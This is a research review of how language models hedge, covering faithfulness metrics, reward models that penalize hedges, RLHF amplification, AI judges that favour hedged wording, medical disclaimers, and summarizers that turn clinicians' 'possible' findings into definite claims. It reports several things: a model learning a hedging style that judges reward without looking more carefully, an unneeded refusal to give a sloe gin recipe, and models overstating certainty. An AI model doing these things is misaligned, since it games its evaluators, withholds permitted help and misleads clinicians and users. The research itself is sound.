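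(sum of the confidence in each sentence with the hedge) / (number of such sentences).

If a model writes "likely" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value for "likely" is 0.8. Confidence again comes from agreement between samples. Sentences without a hedge form their own category, and rare hedges don't count.

Seven metrics describe these values. Two measure the error from using a hedge's value to predict the confidence of new sentences, either in the same dataset or in a different one. Two are coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The first measures how much a single hedge's value changes between datasets, and lower is better. The second measures how much the values of different hedges vary within a dataset, and a low result means the hedges are nearly interchangeable. A rank correlation shows whether the hedges keep their order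 across datasets. The last two metrics compare the values with the model's accuracy and its cMFG across datasets.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Variation of one hedge between datasets | Variation among hedges in a dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
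| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Hedging words had fairly stable meanings within a dataset, but in all 13 models the error was larger on other datasets. For GPT-5 it more than doubled, so a table that converts these words to confidence levels could be badly wrong for mathematics if it was made from trivia questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like the most consistent model, but the values of its hedges barely differ. If their average is 0.8, a coefficient of variation of 0.08 corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Values this close together carry over easily to new datasets because they distinguish so little. Larger models generally had smaller errors but also less variation among their hedges.

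The order of the hedges seemed more stable, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models. Much of that correlation came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It didn't fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the models they report on, the presence of a hedge is a more dependable signal than the choice between "likely" and "possibly".

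In seven models, the model's average confidence when it used a given hedge had a correlation above 0.6 with accuracy across datasets, so the same word came with more confidence on easier datasets. This would happen if a model's hedges depended little on its confidence, because the average confidence for each hedge would then follow the average for the dataset.

When Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt on four models, the variation among hedges fell in all of them, for example from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the suspicion that such prompts raise cMFG partly by adding hedges rather than placing them better.

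### Training hedges to follow sample agreement

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on their own answers with hedges added. A model first answered each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times. The researchers measured confidence in each answer as the share of the other samples that didn't contradict it. They then matched that confidence to a hedge, using a scale drawn from research on how people interpret such words. "Possible" covers 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" 0.55 to 0.70 and "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90. A second model worked the hedges into the sentences. At a confidence of 0.6, the bridge answer becomes "It is likely that the bridge opened in 1912." The method doesn't use the correct answers, because it aims to change only how the model words its answers.

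The cMFG on PopQA rose from 0.52 to 0.71 for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo 2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B. Prompting the same models to hedge gave 0.55 to 0.59. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. The OLMo scores are slightly higher than a model could reach by using the same hedge in every answer. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

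Many of the resulting answers would be strange to read. OLMo 2 13B labeled 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it answered that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it. This answer is faithful by the formula, since other samples named other people, but "I don't know" would be clearer to a user than a name combined with a denial. The accuracy figures don't show this problem because Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, even after "it is impossible that".

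The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy on a wider range of tasks. The same fine-tuning method reduced Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over ten datasets from 55% to 38%, though Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at 31%. The method also made the hedges repetitive.

Their alternative separates confidence from wording. Reinforcement learning first trains the model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches how well the model's samples agree with it. The training also rewards correct answers and gives extra weight to responses whose faithfulness the model predicted well. A second model then turns the scores into varied hedges. After training on 2,000 PopQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.82 on the revised cMFG and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83, with average accuracies of 41% and 57%. Developers can change the hedging style without retraining, but the second model has to edit every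 response.

### Hedging too much

A hedge is informative only if the model leaves it out when it is sure. Putting "probably" in every answer is as useless as giving every answer the same numerical confidence. Even Eikema and colleagues' method made some confident answers too doubtful. Compared with the original model, its best version lost the most faithfulness on questions where the model's confidence was high.

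Training on long chains of thought can make a model hedge excessively even when it isn't told to hedge. Gani and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5-7B and in the Llama model from the previous section. On graduate-level questions, the average decisiveness of Qwen's wording fell from 0.959 to 0.584, while its confidence computed from token probabilities fell only from 0.909 to 0.822.

Whether a text seems to hedge too much, or its wording seems to reflect confidence at all, also depends on how one measures confidence. Across the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested, the decisiveness of a chain of thought had a rank correlation of 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence from repeated samples.

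Hedges that models add without being asked carry some information about accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2% of unhedged ones, so the absence of a hedge was little reassurance. Tao and colleagues found that asking models to hedge made their wording a better guide to accuracy. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, it raised the AUROC of the wording from 0.567 to 0.665. But a measure based on the variation among repeated samples reached 0.808 on the same dataset, so the wording still left out much of the information in the samples.

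Declining to answer is the main alternative to hedging, but it withholds right answers along with wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. They argue that the model should give these answers with a hedge instead. This keeps the information available, but because the model's confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, it would still hedge many right answers and leave some wrong ones unhedged.

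They also warn that a model may learn to sound uncertain without being uncertain, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Training examples that answer "I don't know" can also teach a model to deny knowing facts it knows, and what a model knows changes as training continues.

### When the samples repeat an error

If all 20 samples give 1912 as the year the bridge opened, stating that year without a hedge gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1.0, even if the bridge opened in 1913. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, post-trained models often repeated their confident errors across samples. A perfectly faithful model would state such errors without a hedge.

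Improving the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can also weaken the match between its wording and its internal confidence, which cMFG measures. *MetaFaith* tested a method designed to match confidence to accuracy by having the model list relevant facts and reflect on them first. Across four models and four datasets, the method lowered cMFG from a range of 0.51 to 0.62 to a range of 0.17 to 0.29.

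Token probabilities and probes could still detect some confident errors that sample agreement misses, so Yona, Geva and Matias go too far in arguing that only more knowledge can correct what they call "honest mistakes". If a post-trained model's samples are overconfident, hedges based on them will be overconfident too, even when the wording faithfully reflects the samples.

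## Raters and reward models that score hedged answers lower

Post-trained models rarely hedge unless a prompt asks them to. A popular explanation is that raters dislike hedges and preference training teaches the model to avoid them. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that confident invention is a structural result of RLHF, because raters "penalize responses that admit uncertainty". The essay supports this with chat transcripts and earlier research but has no new measurements.

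The explanation holds only if raters choose hedged answers less often because of the hedges, reward models learn this preference, and training with those reward models makes language models hedge less. Researchers have tested each claim, but mostly in separate studies of different models.

### How often raters reject hedged texts

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public preference datasets for hedges and for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the table's last column follows from the other two.

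| Texts that contain | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often such a text was the rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 52.9% |
| An emphatic phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% | 52.0% |

Raters rejected both hedged and emphatic texts slightly more often than they chose them, so they did not favor emphatic certainty. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types directly, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than hedged or emphatic ones, and hedged texts 8% less often than emphatic ones. If only the hedge or emphatic phrase mattered, raters should have chosen hedged and emphatic texts about equally often, since both lost to plain texts by the same margin. Other differences between the texts therefore probably affected these results.

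Answer quality is the obvious possible explanation. If weak answers contain more hedges, even raters who care only about content will reject hedged answers more often. In the malaria pair from the first section, for example, a rater would reject "I don't know what malaria is" for its lack of information, whatever they thought of hedges. Raters' dislike of hedges could also be stronger than these figures suggest, because most pairs differ in ways that matter more to a rater than one "I think". The counts can't distinguish these cases. One of the four datasets also has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the preferences may not come from people.

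In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. Paid raters who didn't know about these instructions marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of the texts themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Texts with a factual error, according to raters | According to the researchers |
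|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts had the most errors, and raters found the fewest in them. Raters may therefore favour plain answers because they miss errors in confident text, even if they don't dislike hedges. Raters who dislike hedges need different instructions, while those who miss errors need more time or better ways to check facts.

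The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages are consistent with errors in 14 of 57 assertive texts and 6 of 48 cautious ones. The cautious instruction also changed more than the tone. It tended to produce shorter texts with fewer claims that could be wrong, and it raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how highly other raters scored its quality. They point out that assertiveness could raise quality scores, or higher quality could make a text seem more assertive. The wording of their question makes the second explanation more likely, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and good answers tend to be persuasive. No experiment described here asked human raters to choose between the same answer with and without a hedge, which would be the most direct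 test of whether hedging lowers their ratings.

### Reward models penalize hedges more clearly

Researchers can easily test whether a reward model penalizes hedging by changing one phrase in an answer and comparing the scores. Zhou and colleagues did this with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They asked for the capitals of various countries and scored openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

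These scores have a meaning in terms of preferences. Developers usually train a reward model by minimizing

−ln σ(R(w) − R(l)),

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, R(w) is the score of the answer that raters preferred and R(l) the score of the one they rejected. A gap of d between two scores then amounts to a prediction that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(d). The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets that trained this reward model, raters preferred plain texts only slightly more often.

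Part of this difference is reasonable because the test changed only the opening, while the texts in the datasets differed in many ways at once, which dilutes the effect of any single phrase. But an opening like "I think it's" is unlike the full answers in the training data, so its score may not indicate how the reward model treats a complete hedged answer.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer reward models on complete answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. They measured how often the right answer scored higher than a wrong one, then measured again with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer only. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, before and after a correction described below.

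| Reward model | Accuracy lost, original | Accuracy lost, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

All five reward models penalized the hedge, by 22.6 points on average. The OpenAssistant model had a smaller penalty than the newer models, but it also had less accuracy to lose, because it was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones and close to chance on one of the mathematics tests. The newer models' results give no evidence that better reward models have solved the problem. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major ranking of reward models at the time of the study, scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time on school mathematics.

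Some preference for plain answers is legitimate. Fein and colleagues propose that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. The original reward models mostly scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. One exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on a dataset with especially plausible wrong answers. The penalty may also depend on the phrase. A single "probably" might lower the score less than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which expresses a lot of doubt.

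### Removing the penalty from a reward model

The correction uses the same idea as the steering experiments in an earlier section. Fein and colleagues took the average activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without a hedge, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. Before the reward model computes its score from the activations h, a program replaces them with

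h − (p · h)p,

where p · h measures how far the activations lie along p. The new activations contain nothing along this direction, so the part of the score that depended on it disappears. The method needs no retraining.

The correction removed nearly all of the penalty, as the last column of the table shows. It also made the remaining preference depend on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had originally scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version for 99.7% of the questions on which it ranked the answers correctly, and for 98.6% of those on which it didn't. After the correction, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the reward model now tended to favour the hedge on questions it got wrong. The activations had evidently already contained information about the model's own errors, but the penalty on hedges had masked it.

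The reward models' accuracy on a broad benchmark averaged 70.1% both before and after the correction. The same technique was less reliable for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high" to answers and tested whether a reward model scored answers higher for stating more confidence when it could answer the question. Removing the directions for the three labels raised the correlation between this preference and the model's ability to answer from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In the second model, those directions apparently carried useful information as well as bias.

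Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with either version of the reward, so their results establish the bias in reward models but not its effect on assistants trained with those models.

### Hedges before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues looked for that effect by comparing models from different stages of training. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express its certainty, and counted hedges and emphatic phrases. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF model did the reverse. The same reversal appeared between the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2. Zhou and colleagues conclude that RLHF introduced the preference for sounding certain.

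The comparison has several weaknesses. The LLaMA-2 chat models went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so either could have caused the change. The GPT-3 versions separate the two stages, but OpenAI didn't fully disclose how it trained these commercial products, and they may have differed in other ways. More accurate models should also hedge less, so some of the shift could be appropriate.

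Raters in Zhou and colleagues' datasets disfavoured both hedges and emphatic phrases, so if RLHF had simply copied their preferences, both should have become rarer and plain statements should have replaced them. The instructions to express certainty may explain why this didn't happen, since they left the models little room for a plain statement. If so, the experiment measures which phrase a model chooses when it has to choose one, not how often it hedges in ordinary use.

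Evidence from ordinary prompts is even weaker. In the *MetaFaith* experiments from the previous section, base models scored no better than post-trained ones on faithful hedging, and Tülu 3's score barely changed between supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. The models seldom hedged before preference training, so it can't have removed many hedges.

Hosking and colleagues also compared models, and found that Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Llama 2 was trained with RLHF, while Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores in a different way. They call this preliminary evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways. But post-training can add cautious language as well as remove it. In one of their examples, Llama 2 was asked how to make sloe gin and warned that doing so might be illegal, without giving a recipe, while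 Command gave one.

### A controlled test with stated confidence

A better experiment would train one model twice and change only the reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for stated confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They first appended random confidence scores, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to answers. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copy of an answer higher, even when the answer was bad.

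They then fine-tuned a reward model to correct this. They trained it to score the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence copy when raters had chosen the answer, and below it when raters had rejected the answer. This requires no new ratings, because the existing preferences indicate which answers deserve confidence.

Finally, they trained Llama3-8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. In all but one of the PPO runs, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. The table shows averages over six datasets on which the model answered without a chain of thought.

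| Version of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE, stated | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 |
| PPO, no requests for confidence | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 |
| PPO with requests, original reward model | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 |
| PPO with requests, corrected reward model | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| PPO with requests, adjusted reward | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the reward model. With the original reward model, PPO made stated confidence less calibrated and lowered its AUROC almost to chance. With the corrected one, both measures improved and accuracy held up. This is good evidence that a bias in a reward model changes how a trained model reports its confidence.

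Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary PPO harmed calibration, but the second row doesn't support this. ECE was slightly lower on average than before PPO, and lower on four of the six datasets. A reward model can only influence confidence scores that appear in the training responses. Since no prompt asked for a score, the reward model's preference for high scores probably had little effect.

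The last row leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. If r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r̄ a running average of recent rewards, and s the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the model receives

r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

For example, if r̄ is 0, a good answer with r = 1 receives a reward of 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1. A bad answer with r = −1 receives −1.8 at 0.9 and −0.2 at 0.1. Higher confidence therefore increases the reward only for answers that are better than average. The method still relies on the reward model to score answers accurately, so a confident error that the reward model scores highly would receive a bonus.

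These experiments measured the confidence scores that models gave when prompted, not the hedges they chose to use. Even the lowest ECE in the table, 0.334, is high. To apply the same design to hedges, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and the other with the corrected version from Fein and colleagues, then count the hedges in their answers.

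### How a small preference can grow

It may seem that the slight preference in Zhou and colleagues' datasets is too weak to matter. A simple calculation shows that training can amplify it. Imagine that raters see two versions of the same answer, one plain and one hedged, and choose the plain one 55% of the time. The loss for the reward model is lowest when σ(d) = 0.55, so the gap between the two scores is

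d = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

RLHF then usually maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before RLHF, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. The weight β determines how strongly the training resists such movement. The best possible model under this objective has a known form:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(reward(answer)/β) / Z,

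where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when one compares the hedged and plain answers. The odds of a hedge are simply multiplied by exp(−d/β).

With β = 0.1, this factor is exp(−2.0), or about 0.13. If the model hedged 30% of its answers before RLHF, the odds of a hedge fall from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 0.058, which is a probability of about 5%. RLHF has then removed about five out of six hedges, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

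This happens because dividing by β = 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, which turns odds of 45 to 55 against the hedge into about 1 to 7. The table gives the share of hedged answers after training for other values, always starting from 30%.

| Raters who choose the plain answer | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 28% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 55% | 26% | 14% | 5% | 0.8% |
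| 45% | 34% | 54% | 76% | 96% |

The first two rows roughly match two readings of Zhou and colleagues' result that raters chose plain texts 9% more often than hedged ones. If the 9% is a difference in percentage points, raters chose the plain text about 55% of the time. If it is a ratio, they chose it about 52% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the model would keep about half of its hedges. DPO has the same optimum when raters disagree about the same pair, as in the earlier example where a 60% preference for 1912 produced odds of 115 to 1.

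This calculation simplifies real training. It assumes that the plain and hedged answers are otherwise identical and that the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly. It also assumes that the preference is the same for every question, although raters might welcome a hedge about next year's weather and dislike one about the capital of France. It assumes that training reaches the optimum, while developers usually stop earlier. Finally, it assumes that before training the model hedges 30% of the time on each question. If it instead hedged 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the others, about 8% of its answers would still contain a hedge after training.

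The calculation therefore shows only that a weak preference among raters can strongly affect a model, not how many hedges any real model loses. The small percentages in the datasets are thus no reason to dismiss the explanation. The bottom row of the table shows the same amplification in the other direction. If 55% of raters favoured the hedged answer, the share of hedges would rise from 30% to 76%.

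### A judge that rewards hedges

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, found that AI judges, which many researchers use in place of human raters, preferred hedged answers. They took 96 answers that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts pictures and text, gave about images. They reworded the answers without changing their claims, for example from "there is" to "there appears to be", and added introductions such as "Based on the visual information in the image".

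Three AI judges all gave the reworded answers higher scores on average. The average rose from 2.38 to 2.58 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 2.19 to 2.35 with Claude Opus 5 and from 2.13 to 2.29 with GPT-5.5. The judges also flagged fewer of the reworded answers for describing things that weren't in the image, but the difference was only one to three answers out of 96. Liang and colleagues added hedges and introductions together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the hedges.

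The same tendency appeared in a large preference dataset labeled by AI judges, where the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on these preferences, LLaVA-1.5-7B produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before and used the phrase "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

This is the most direct evidence so far that preference training changes how often a model hedges, but here the training increased hedging, while the popular explanation is that it reduces it. One possible reason is that the judges were looking for false claims about an image, and "there appears to be a dog" is harder to call false than "there is a dog". A rater who wants a useful answer to a factual question has less reason to reward this kind of caution.

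Liang and colleagues treat the extra hedges as a fault because the model learned a style that judges liked instead of looking at the image more carefully. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges could therefore correct a lack of hedging by adding hedges that are meaningless.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

People who argue that assistants have become less cautious can cite the decline in medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted answers with an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is an AI and not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

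The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The yearly averages also depend on which companies' models they include, because differences between companies were larger than the whole decline. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But the choice of models doesn't fully explain the decline, since the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

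The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, and 97% of the answers told the user to consult a professional. Grok 3, which is in both studies, gave no disclaimers by the narrower definition, but 89% of its answers in Reis and colleagues' study contained an explicit or urgent referral. The questions differed, and an AI model did most of the rating, with only moderate to substantial agreement with doctors, but these differences alone don't easily explain such a large gap.

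The rate of explicit disclaimers also varies from test to test, even for the same model, rather than simply rising or falling with each generation. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4o's disclaimers on mammograms had dropped to zero by November 2024. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers to questions about children's hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included disclaimers in all of their answers to 25 written questions about back pain, but in none of their answers to five questions with images.

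Even a perfect measurement of the decline in disclaimers wouldn't show what caused it. Between 2022 and 2025, developers changed their training data, training methods, safety policies and instructions to raters, and the models became more accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). Developers may have decided that better models needed fewer warnings, or users may have complained about the warnings. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the trend to particular changes, because companies don't publish how they produce disclaimers.

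Disclaimers are also a poor substitute for hedges here. A base model continuing ordinary web text has little reason to write that it is an AI and not a doctor, so developers probably added such sentences during post-training. Their disappearance is therefore a change from one kind of post-training to another, and it isn't evidence that post-training removes doubt the base model would have expressed.

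A disclaimer also doesn't have to reflect doubt about the answer. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relation to the share of potentially harmful answers. Ten cases is a small sample, but a standard warning that appears equally often on good and bad advice can't help a patient tell them apart.

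### What this implies for current assistants

Raters' dislike of hedges may have removed them from current commercial assistants' answers, but this is an inference. The bias against hedged answers is well established in open reward models and persists in recent ones. Leng and colleagues showed that such a bias can change a model's stated confidence, and Liang and colleagues showed that preferences can change how often a model hedges. But the companies behind the leading assistants don't publish their reward models or preference data, so outsiders can't check whether they have already corrected the bias.

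Other parts of training can also teach a model to leave out hedges. Pretraining text is often authoritative, the examples in supervised fine-tuning may contain few hedges, and grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need raters. A developer who only told raters to value hedges would leave these other pressures in place.

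Researchers could separate the causes by testing saved copies of one model from every training stage, like those of Tülu 3. They would ask each copy the same ordinary questions, without telling it to express certainty, and compare how often it hedges consistent answers with how often it hedges answers that vary. If the hedges on varying answers first disappeared during preference training, but remained when the developer used a corrected reward model, the raters' preferences would be the likely cause. If the base model already lacked those hedges, its reluctance to hedge would have come from pretraining.

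## Clinical notes and research findings rewritten with more certainty

A model can also drop another writer's hedges. A radiologist may write that a shadow on an X-ray could be pneumonia, and a model that shortens or simplifies the report may write that the patient has pneumonia. Researchers can measure this loss by comparing the two texts, without needing to know the model's confidence or the correct diagnosis.

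### Five levels of doubt in clinical notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. They marked 9,184 medical terms that came with an expression of how certain the writer was, and sorted these expressions into five levels of certainty.

| Level | Typical expressions | Marked terms |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | 3,233 |
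| Probably present | "likely", "most consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "too small to characterize" | 467 |
| Still to be checked | "rule out", "?" | 706 |

The scale has no level for conditions that are definitely present, because a definite claim needs no special expression. A model that drops "possible" from "possible pneumonia" therefore makes a definite claim.

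Du and colleagues labeled the documents with fixed rules to avoid using one language model to judge others. A program searches each sentence for the listed expressions and takes the words before or after them. For example, "no evidence of" applies to the words that follow it, while "is indeterminate" applies to the words before it. If an expression covers two conditions joined by "or", the program makes an entry for each. It then matches the words to a medical vocabulary to find the exact term.

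Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 entries from 90 documents. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average they judged 82% of the entries to have both the right term and the right expression, so nearly one entry in five may be wrong. If the program attached "no" to the wrong condition, a faithful summary could count as a distortion.

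The correct level of certainty is also partly a matter of opinion. "Concerning for" counts as probable in the paper's main list of expressions and as possible in its full list. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) notes that radiologists interpret hedges very differently from one another.

Three models either summarized each document for the next clinician or rewrote it for a patient. A second version of each prompt included instructions to use only information from the source and not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones. Except in the first column of figures, the percentages below cover only the terms that appeared in the model's text.

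| Model and task | Terms kept | Level kept | Made definite | Level kept, with instruction | Made definite, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.3% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 62.5% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, summary | 53.4% | 44.4% | 37.9% | 56.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 32.8% | 33.6% | 45.0% | 43.4% | 40.1% |
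| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 46.5% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 46.1% | 37.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, for patients | 48.1% | 37.8% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 34.4% |

In plain summaries, the models kept the original level of certainty for 43% to 46% of the terms they included and turned about two in five into definite claims. They made smaller shifts towards certainty in only 5% to 6% and added doubt in about 2%. The summaries also left out about half of all marked terms, which is often appropriate in a summary, unlike removing the doubt from a term that is kept. As a result, fewer than a quarter of all marked terms reached the next clinician with their original level of certainty.

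The figure of two in five is probably too high. More than a third of the marked terms are plain negations, and the paper doesn't explain how it determined the level of certainty in the rewritten text. If the program searched for the same expressions, "You do not have pneumonia" would count as a definite claim of pneumonia, because it contains none of the nine listed expressions for absence. The four outcomes also add up to only 90% to 92% for plain summaries and 84% to 87% for plain patient versions, and the paper doesn't account for the rest.

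The instruction raised survival in summaries by 12 to 19 percentage points. This effect is firmer evidence because the same labels and rules applied with and without the instruction. Some of the gain may come from copying, since the instruction also asked the models to stay close to the original level of detail.

The models can recognize most of these expressions. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short passages and asked for the level of certainty in each, its answers matched the labels 78.4% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the labels. It was best at recognizing absence and worst at telling "possible" from the neighboring levels. Du and colleagues conclude that the models can identify doubt but give it low priority when they compress a text.

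BERTScore, a common automatic measure of text similarity, is barely sensitive to this problem. With the instruction, the score of Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries rose from 83.5% to 85.9%, while the rate at which they preserved the original level of certainty rose by 19 points. A hospital that evaluated a summarizer only by similarity could easily miss that its summaries left out uncertainty in the original text.

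### Comparing the certainty of two texts

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the change with a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, instead of a list of expressions. They gave it the original and the rewritten text without revealing which was which. The judge either picked the text that presented its main finding more confidently and rated the difference as clear or slight, or chose "no clear difference".

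The judge compared every pair twice, once in each order. If it favored the same text both times but by different amounts, the researchers used the smaller difference. If its two judgments contradicted each other, they reported the pair separately. Their main measure is the share of rewrites that were more certain or less certain than the original.

The researchers chose to compare texts directly because classifiers that score one text at a time can give near-maximum scores to both cautious and confident claims. One such classifier gave a certainty score of 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it.

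To check the judge, 129 people each compared 20 of the 240 pairs. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Belem and colleagues then compared each person's ratings with the average of the others. The typical rank correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for the judge. The judge therefore matches the general opinion better than a typical reader does, though not precisely.

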